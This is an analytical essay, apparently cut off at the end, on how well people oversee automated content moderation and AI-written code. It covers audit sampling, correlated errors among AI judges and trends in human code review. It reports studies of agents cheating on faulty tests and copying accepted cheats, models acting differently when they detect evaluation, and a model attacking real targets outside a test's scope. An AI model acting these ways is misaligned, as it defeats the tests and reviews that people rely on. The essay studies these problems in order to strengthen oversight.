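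A platform can also have many moderators and a very high rate of automation. Papaevangelou and Votta calculated that in 2023 TikTok had one moderator for every 21,000 users in the EU, while YouTube had one for every 211,000. Yet TikTok was among the heaviest users of automation. It may have been removing more content of every kind, or keeping its moderators for difficult cases. This is a problem for using the human share to measure oversight, since the platform with the lowest share may have the most people reviewing content.

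### What to record besides the share

Software makes most removals at TikTok and Facebook, and its share at TikTok has risen since 2023 by an uncertain amount. Both companies have probably replaced some human review. The evidence doesn't establish that the human share is falling at a common rate across platforms, and for X and Pinterest it doesn't even establish the current share. TikTok's rise from 62% to 93.8% partly reflects the addition of comments to the figures, so extending that trend is a poor way to predict when people will stop reviewing code.

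A more useful measure would start with the number of items people examined, including those they left unchanged. That number alone would distinguish the two ways the human share could reach 5%. The measure would also need a clear definition of an item, so that adding comments or adverts started a new series instead of extending the old one unnoticed.

A measure of the human share should also account for how difficult the items were. A platform could keep its human share at 20% by sending moderators obvious spam and letting software handle every possible threat. One way to estimate difficulty is to have two people judge some of the same items separately and see how often they disagree. The software's confidence score would be a poor substitute, since it can be high for satire that people disagree about.

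Time per item would help to show whether people are examining what they review. Twenty million reviews take about 667,000 hours at two minutes each and about 56,000 hours at ten seconds each. A company that moved from two minutes to ten seconds would cut human review time by more than 90% without changing the human share.

Finally, the measure should include how often people change what the software decided or recommended. Platforms already publish similar figures for complaints, and the European Commission has counted almost 50 million reversed decisions. TikTok also reinstated about 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, equal to about 5% of the number it removed. But these figures mostly cover removals and don't show how often moderators disagree with the software in ordinary review.

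No single number is enough to judge human oversight of moderation. If reviewers change only 0.5% of decisions, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may be clicking "approve" without checking. Spending five minutes on each of many difficult items would suggest that the software is good, while spending five seconds would suggest that reviewers aren't checking. Targets could also distort these numbers, since reviewers rewarded for changing decisions might start changing correct ones.

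Someone outside the company would also need to check the figures. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing transparency reports with the database, and then the database with the platform's underlying records, which the DSA lets regulators and approved researchers request. Comparing the reports with the database can reveal contradictions like Meta's, but if a platform has given the same wrong number in both, only the underlying records can reveal the error.

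A software team could likewise record how many AI-written changes people opened, how risky those changes were, how long people spent on them, and how many they rejected or altered. A team that approves 1,000 changes a week could report a human share of 100%. But if the median review took eight seconds and nobody asked for a correction, its managers would have good reason to doubt that anyone was reading the code.

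## Whether auditing a sample can replace reviewing every item

A team that gets too many AI-written changes to read carefully, say 1,000 a week, could pick 20 at random and spend an hour on each instead of approving every change in eight seconds. It could then use the results to judge the rest. Platforms already audit moderation decisions in a similar way. If such audits work well enough, people could oversee the work well while examining only a tiny share of it.

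### What a random sample can show

Suppose a platform picks 1,000 moderation decisions at random and experts find that 10 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 1.6%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated rate and n is the number of decisions checked.

As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, the margin of error barely depends on the total number of decisions, so 1,000 checks work about as well for a platform that makes a billion decisions as for one that makes a million. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 checks take one person about a day. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

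If the experts find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. When the error rate is p, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. After 1,000 clean checks, the platform can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 0.3%.

By the same formula, people need to check about 300,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. At 30 seconds per post, this takes 2,500 hours and costs $50,000 at $20 an hour, which a large platform could afford. At one hour per code change, it takes 300,000 hours and costs $30 million at $100 an hour. A team that merges 1,000 changes a week would need almost six years to produce that many.

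Even the smaller audit is slow for code. An engineer who checks 20 changes a week needs about a year to reach 1,000. By then the team may have switched to a different AI model, so the average would partly include results from a model it no longer uses.

### Finding what the software missed

An audit of removed posts can't reveal the rule-breaking posts that software left up, because they aren't in the sample. Facebook (2021) acknowledged a similar problem with its rate of finding hate speech before users reported it, which was over 97%. That rate didn't reflect the hate speech Facebook had missed, so the company treated prevalence as its most important measure.

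Meta's *Prevalence* says the company estimates prevalence by sampling views of content and having reviewers label the posts in them. It counts views because one post may reach a million people and another nobody. It gives a range of 0.18% to 0.20% as an example result.

A range that narrow would require a simple random sample of about 730,000 views, which would take about 6,000 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Meta reduces the uncertainty for some types of violation by sampling more heavily where they are more common. For very rare violations, it gives only an upper limit, such as 0.04%. By the 3/n rule, a sample of 7,500 views with no violations would be enough to set that limit.

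Meta's prevalence figures also leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. Because they are based on views, they give little weight to a death threat that only its target sees.

Prevalence can also change when moderation doesn't. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Stricter gambling rules slightly raised the share of YouTube views that went to rule-breaking videos, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes an increase in violent content in the first half of 2026 to real-world events.

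### High accuracy with low recall

The DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, according to Trujillo and colleagues. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015 for user posts, which, taken literally, means its software was right 99% of the time but missed 99.85% of violations.

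Both can be true if violations are rare. The table shows counts that would produce figures like these for a million posts on each platform:

| | Like Facebook's figures | Like YouTube's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 10,800 |
| Rightly removed | 520 | 16 |
| Missed | 480 | 10,784 |
| Wrongly removed | 22 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 99.95% | 98.92% |
| Recall | 52% | 0.15% |

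It is doubtful that YouTube's software misses almost everything. YouTube also reported a recall of 0.9996 for adverts, and Trujillo and colleagues question what the figures mean because the contrast is so extreme.

The platforms' own numbers give another reason for doubt. Every error is either a missed violation or a wrong removal, so accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the tested items broke the rules:

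| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |

TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads, so a set in which 96% of items broke the rules can't be a random sample of uploads. TikTok may have tested its software mostly on content that it had already flagged. If so, the software's 94% recall is weak evidence of how well it catches violations that nobody flagged. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items under the usual definitions, though averaging across countries might explain the mismatch.

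Facebook's recall of 52% may be lower than TikTok's 94% only because Facebook looked harder for what it missed. The figures are not a sound basis for ranking the platforms until the platforms explain which items they tested.

Precision is easier to estimate, because a platform only has to check a sample of its removals. In late 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was wrong, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta also said these mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of everything posted. Even if the share were 0.05%, Meta would have made 100 million mistakes in three months if users had posted 200 billion items. Meta reported precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026.

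### Checking risky items more often

Auditors can find more violations for the same effort if they check risky items more often, but they must then correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall rate. Suppose software sorts a million posts into 10,000 that look risky and 990,000 that look harmless. Reviewers check 500 from each group and find 100 violations among the risky posts and one among the others. The raw rate of 101 in 1,000 greatly overstates the rate across the platform. Scaling each result to the size of its group gives an estimated 2,000 violations among the risky posts and 1,980 among the rest, or about 0.4% of all posts.

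About half of the estimated violations are in the group that the software rated harmless, and that half is based on a single post. If reviewers had found no violations there, the overall estimate would have been 0.2%, and if they had found two, it would have been 0.6%. A platform that checked only risky posts would find violations quickly but would miss the half that the software rated harmless.

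Pinterest uses a more refined version every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from Pinterest's moderation models. Every item that someone viewed has some chance of selection. Pinterest then estimates prevalence as:

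Σ(vᵢyᵢ/pᵢ) ÷ Σ(vᵢ/pᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the number of views of item i, yᵢ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is its chance of being sampled. Dividing by pᵢ gives more weight to items that were unlikely to be sampled, which corrects for sampling risky items more often.

Across three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as same-sized samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5% to 6.5% in weekly prevalence. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so sampling can reveal problems that reports and appeals miss.

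A software team could likewise audit more of the changes that affect payments or passwords, while still reading some that look trivial in case it has misjudged which changes are risky.

### What a sample needs to give people control

An audit helps people control a system only under four conditions:

1. They select items at random, or at least with known probabilities.
2. The checker can recognise an error.
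3. The harm done before they discover a problem is tolerable.
4. Someone has the power to act on the result.

Random selection is easy for a platform, which can log every decision and view. Outsiders usually can't draw a random sample themselves. When Facebook had outside experts assess its sampling methods, it gave them confidential details of the process but no access to user data, according to its *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019). They could judge whether the design was sound but couldn't check the results by drawing their own sample.

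Software teams can also sample changes from a log, but a serious fault may span several changes. Five changes that are harmless separately might together let an attacker read customer data, and a random sample would rarely include all five. AI-written research has a problem similar to missed violations in content moderation. If an AI system tries ten analyses and reports only the one that worked, an audit of finished papers won't include the other nine.

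Errors are easier for a checker to recognise in some kinds of post or work than in others. For many posts, Meta can have two people label a sample and ask a third to settle disagreements. But Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it couldn't give prevalence figures for misinformation, though it does for bullying, presumably because reviewers often can't tell whether a claim is false just by reading it. Much AI work presents the same difficulty, since a wrong analysis may look just like a right one.

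If an engineer recognises only half of the serious faults, 1,000 clean checks put the upper limit on the fault rate at about 0.6%, not 0.3%, and finding a one-in-100,000 failure takes 600,000 checks. More checks won't reveal a fault that no engineer on the team would recognise.

Auditing a sample leaves more time for each check, which may make the checks better. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after they were promoted. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. With 20 hours a week for review, a team could spend an hour on each of 20 changes or 72 seconds on each of 1,000. The hour-long reviews would probably give the team a much better idea of how often its AI system makes serious mistakes.

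AI systems increasingly do the checking too. At Pinterest, a language model labels the daily samples, while people check a random subset of its labels and maintain sets of expert-labelled examples for testing it. Dobi and colleagues report that this cuts the cost per label by about 95%, and that the model performs about as well as human reviewers on the test sets. In March 2026, Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence.

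Even a very good AI labeller can badly misestimate how common a rare violation is. Suppose 0.1% of views break a rule, and the labeller catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless content. The estimated prevalence will be about 1.1%, eleven times too high. People can correct this with the formula (m − f)/(r − f), where m is the measured prevalence, f is the share of harmless items the labeller wrongly flags, and r is the share of violations it catches. But if they think f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate will be about 0.2%, twice the true rate.

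Labelling more items wouldn't fix this. Dobi and colleagues say that when poor judgement is the main problem, Pinterest has to improve its instructions to the model and have people check more of the labels. So people can keep control of an automated audit while labelling few items themselves only if they know the labeller's error rates very precisely.

A more basic limit is that an audit finds problems only after they have begun to cause harm. Suppose a platform makes 100 million decisions a year and one in 100,000 is a grave mistake. If it audits 1,000 random decisions a day, it will take 300 days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one grave mistake, and about 820 will have happened by then. This may be acceptable if the mistake is losing a user's holiday photos, but not if it is ignoring a credible threat to kill someone.

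Even a single failure in code may do unacceptable harm. If one change among 1,000 exposes customer data, a random audit of 20 has only a 2% chance of including it, even if the team holds back the whole batch until the audit is finished. The team would need a safeguard that applies to every change, such as automated tests, limits on what agents can access, or human review of any change involving customer data. Sampling can replace most human review of ordinary posts, but for code that could do irreversible harm, it can only measure how well the other safeguards work.

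How often a company samples also affects how much harm it prevents. Meta reported that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of posts the company wrongly removed. Doubling that number for two days would raise the quarter's total by only about 2%, so a quarterly audit could easily miss such a bug. A large enough daily audit would probably reveal it.

Platforms can act on their audits. When prevalence changes by more than a set amount in a week, Pinterest's system alerts an employee, who can investigate which part of the service has changed. Regulators and users are less able to act because they mostly depend on what the company publishes.

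A software team has at least as much power over its agents, since it can undo changes or stop agents from merging their own work. But acting on an audit may mean missing a deadline, so managers may decide that two serious faults in 50 changes were just bad luck. The team could guard against this by agreeing beforehand what fault rate would require it to stop.

### AI coaching between therapy sessions

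Conversations with an AI coach are much more open-ended than a decision to remove a post, but a clinician can read one far faster than an engineer can review a large code change. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe how the US company Grow Therapy oversaw 352,649 conversations that its therapy clients had with an AI coach between sessions over about ten months.

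Before launch, psychologists wrote the coach's instructions and test cases, and other therapists tried the coach. During each conversation, a second language model checks the client's messages for signs of danger. If it finds a serious sign, it pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist. After the conversation, another model scores it for qualities such as safety and empathy.

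Clinicians then read a subset of the conversations. They prioritise those with safety alerts, sample low-scoring or unusually long ones more heavily, and also read some that no model flagged. Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians approve every reply might make the service less safe, because even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

In these reviews, clinicians noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people. The coach's memory of earlier conversation was making this worse, so the company shortened that memory. Unnecessary interruptions and flattery were both less common in later evaluations. This is good evidence that people can correct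 common faults in complex AI output without reading most of it.

The results are less reassuring about the conversations nobody read. Clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations the scoring model had flagged as low quality as in unflagged ones. This helps in deciding what to read first, but if the model flagged 5% of conversations, those would contain only about 17% of the problems. It would have to flag 20% to include half of them. Scult and colleagues don't report what share it flagged or how many conversations clinicians read.

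Rare disasters would be even harder to find. If the coach gave dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, the whole period would include three or four cases, and a random sample of 3,000 conversations would have about a 3% chance of including one. The company therefore depends on its software to catch such cases. But the live safety model checks the client's messages for danger, so it might miss bad advice given in reply to an ordinary message.

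Three of the five authors work at Grow Therapy, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research. An outside team with access to a random sample of the conversations could check how many problems the company's reviews missed.

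## Whether it matters that AI judges posts but produces the work

In content moderation, people wrote the posts and other people judged them, and then platforms gave much of the judging to software. With AI work, AI replaces the producer first. A developer who used to write code now reads what an agent has written, and a second AI system may later take over the reading too. At Grow Therapy, one language model coaches the clients and other models do most of the checking.

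When Meta replaces a reviewer with a language model, a post's author still knows what they meant and can object to the decision. If AI both writes and reviews a code change, perhaps nobody knows what is in it.

Some research already comes close to having AI both produce the work and judge it. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how AI models review code patches that look right but are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic and drafted the paper. It and another Claude model also classified the reviews, and "no person checked these codes". The three human authors did review the text, and each checked 30 of the 90 patches.

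### Posts that AI writes

The contrast with moderation is fading because AI now also writes many posts. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. In their own data, users who began using more AI then posted 10.7% more often and got 5.6% more engagement per post. This suggests that users have little reason to stop, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the gains.

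The share of AI-generated text varies widely across other sites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates of about 2.5% for Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024 and roughly 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, and the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found that newer social media posts are more likely to carry an AI label, though better detection could explain some of the increase.

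AI increasingly both produces and judges posts. This matters less than it might seem, because a moderator only has to decide whether a post breaks a rule. If a fraudster asks a model to write a scam, a copy of that model may well recognise it as a scam, because the model wrote it on request, not by mistake. A person also usually chooses to publish the post and can appeal if the platform removes it.

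Misinformation is closer to AI work. If a model has wrongly learned from its training data that a drug is safe during pregnancy, it may repeat this in a post it writes for a user who doesn't know better. The same model, working as a moderator, would probably let the post through.

### Mistakes that producer and judge share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It used the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

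Some of this overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which might fool people too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. When they used one model's answers in place of the answer key, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

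Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Separately, they used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model it judged.

Goel and colleagues' measure is a form of kappa, the score for agreement beyond chance that researchers also use for moderators. In this version, the chance level depends on the models' accuracy, since two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

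All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. This correlation doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores. The study also measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are unlike most code or research.

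Studies from 2026 mostly point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge short texts, for instance whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation (φ) between the nine judge models' errors was 0.39, so together the models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth about four to six. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, measured against the majority view of 100 people.

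These tasks resemble moderation more than code review. A platform that replaces thousands of reviewers with one language model, or several similar ones, risks making the same mistake everywhere. When AI also produces the work, there is a further risk that the AI judging it will repeat the mistake of the AI that produced it.

Asking a second AI model to check a forecast may also add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If an AI system wrongly reports that a new market has too little demand, a manager who asks another company's model may get the same wrong answer and feel more confident than they should.

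AI judges can also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared pairs of answers, none of which they had written. On average, an answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Familiar wording may explain much of this gap, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily.

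*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge in a medical test ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of this bias. However, *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. Favouritism may be weaker when a judge applies a safety standard than when it picks the better of two answers. If so, it would be a bigger problem for AI work than for moderation, but one benchmark can't establish this.

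### Cheating that spreads between agents

A fault that gets past a check can also affect what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

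When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code, with labels showing whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents may have taken the label as permission, and the cheat also showed them a method that worked.

Catching cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

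This is a problem for teams that rely on random audits, because undoing a bad change doesn't stop agents that have already seen it from copying it, and the fault rate may rise before the next audit. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

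Warnings from honest agents, however, kept that share at 12%, and when the networks moved on to a new problem, no agent cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is unclear how often this happens in real teams.

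A company's AI agents often run on the same model, so whatever leads one to cheat is likely to affect most of the others. Rule-breaking can also spread among a platform's users. If the platform leaves up a successful scam, other fraudsters may imitate it, but each has to decide to do so, and many users never would.

### Acting differently under test

Testing a moderation classifier on old posts can't change what users wrote. But an AI system that produces work may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and then its test results are a poor guide to its ordinary work.

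The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantial choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. The 43% also depends on an AI judge's scoring of the transcripts.

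A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

Auditing finished work avoids some of this difficulty, because the AI system did the work before anyone selected it for checking. But when work could do serious harm immediately, people have to rely more on tests beforehand.

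### What a company can do that a platform can't

AI is not the only producer that adapts, because some users also change what they do to get past moderation. They misspell banned words, replace them with code words such as "unalive" for "kill", and open new accounts after a suspension. Spammers may try many versions of a message until one gets through. Platforms have therefore had to judge material from people who are trying to get around the rules, whereas much AI work contains only ordinary mistakes.

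A company also has much more control over its AI systems than a platform has over its users. It can log what an agent does at each step, test it before giving it real work, and replace it if it performs badly. It can also put an agent back in the same situation repeatedly to learn why it misbehaved, which a platform can't do with a scammer. The AISI incident shows how useful this can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine evaluation runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the model again in simulated copies of the evaluation and found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

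Companies that use AI work can't always retrain the model themselves. A small software firm can log what its agents do and switch to another model, but it usually depends on the developer for retraining. Retraining can also backfire. Vaid cites earlier research in which penalizing models for cheating taught them to hide it.

### Checks that fail differently

Using a different company's model as the judge seems an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes, but it may help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. This depends on how often each model accepts false claims, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

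p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model produces work, another judges it, and each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. In one set of tests, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both would accept 4.2% of false claims if they were from the same family and 3.3% if they were from different families. Halving the judge's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the 4.2% to 2.9%, a larger improvement than switching to a judge from a different family.

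The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was small and inconsistent. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, these pairs shared slightly fewer false verdicts than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%), but with another method they shared slightly more.

Results for reviewing actual work are somewhat better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so it may simply have been a better reviewer. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

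How much a model gains from reviewing its own code seems to depend on the model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found opposite results for Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and suggests that, while writing the code, Claude had already caught most of what a reviewer could find.

Checks that don't use a language model are more promising, because their errors have different causes from a language model's. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code in which a mathematical solver had proved a security flaw, and asked the models that had written them to look for vulnerabilities. The models found 70 of the flaws and missed 19. The solver caught those 19, but only because people had defined those kinds of flaw precisely enough for it to check. A solver can't check whether a company's market report addresses the right question.

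### How this changes the four claims

The warning that people could lose the ability to notice errors is more plausible for AI work than for moderation, because AI produces the work instead of only judging it. When AI systems make the same mistake, it looks like agreement, and when one agent's cheating is accepted, that can lead others to cheat. But the evidence for this comes from research on language models, not from the history of moderation. If anything, moderation may make the danger look too small, because people wrote most of the posts and could complain about the decisions.

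The proposal to measure oversight by the share of checking that people do becomes weaker when AI produces the work. Suppose two software teams each have people read 5% of their code changes. One team checks the rest with solvers and well-designed tests that people wrote, and the other uses a copy of the model that wrote the code. The human share is the same, but the second team will probably miss many more faults.

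The forecast that people will review less is also somewhat weaker. Meta could compare its models' decisions on posts with those of its experts, and close agreement was a reason to cut human review. A company learns less from testing an AI code reviewer on code written by people, because the reviewer may be worse at catching mistakes that it and the AI writing the company's code both tend to make. The company may still cut human review if it treats agreement between the two models as proof that the code is right.

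The causal claim hardly changes, since volume, cost and speed can push people out of review whoever produces the work.

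## Whether review of AI-written code and research is taking the same course

If volume, cost and speed push people out of review, software teams should be among the first to show it, because AI agents already write a lot of code and many teams record who reviewed it. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, a person or an agent proposes a change as a pull request. Others can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it before someone merges it into the main body of code. The records show whether anyone left a review, but not whether anyone read the code.

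### How many changes people review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents made in public projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI, and people reviewed the remaining 16%.

Many of these projects may never have reviewed much, so this isn't clear evidence that people have largely given up. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

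Review of agents' code has also become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes these projects merged had no human review. By February, the figure was about 12%, slightly lower than the 14% for changes written by people. This is the best evidence against the forecast that people will review less and less AI work.

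However, the reviewer was often the person who had asked the agent for the work. In the average project, that person was the only human reviewer of 40% of the agents' merged changes. For human-written changes, the author was the only person in the discussion 22% of the time. If the agent is only a tool, the person who gave it the task is checking their own work, and independent review is less common for agents' changes than for people's. It is more common if the agent counts as the author, because that person is then an independent reviewer.

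In projects that skipped some reviews, people left 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes. Developers presumably thought test changes were less risky, but a faulty test can miss bugs in the code it checks.

The trend is less encouraging in public projects for AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and counts only formal reviews by a person other than the author. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the changes showed signs of AI use. Some changes without such signs were probably AI-written too, since developers don't always disclose AI use.

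*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did.

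The load on each reviewer at the company doubled, whereas Meta's moderators lost work to software in 2026. With twice as much to review, the company's reviewers may have done some of it less thoroughly.

### How closely people look

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tested whether reviewers become less careful as they get used to AI agents. They followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests 11,429 times over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so people weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

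Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that they couldn't measure whether the agents' code improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Their evidence against this is that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. But people may also learn which tasks to give an agent, in which case the code they review would improve as they gained experience. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar pattern, but it uses the same dataset and so can't settle the question.

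The time people spend reviewing each change would be a better guide, but the available figures mostly measure how long a review stays open, and they conflict. LinearB's *ai in software development* reports that AI-assisted changes cleared review in 3.2 hours, against 4.2 hours for unassisted ones. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from another vendor, Faros AI, in which the median review took more than five times as long on teams that used AI heavily. Even if both are accurate, neither figure shows how long people spent reviewing, since a review that stays open for a day may involve five minutes of reading. In Yu and colleagues' study, reviewers' median response time rose over time from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while they wrote fewer comments.

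Other evidence suggests that people still challenge AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

How often developers review AI-written code may depend on which agent they use. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and found no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer in 79% of them. Reviewers intervened in 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Some of the untouched pull requests may have needed no edits, and some developers may have corrected the agent before it opened the pull request.

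### Letting agents act without asking

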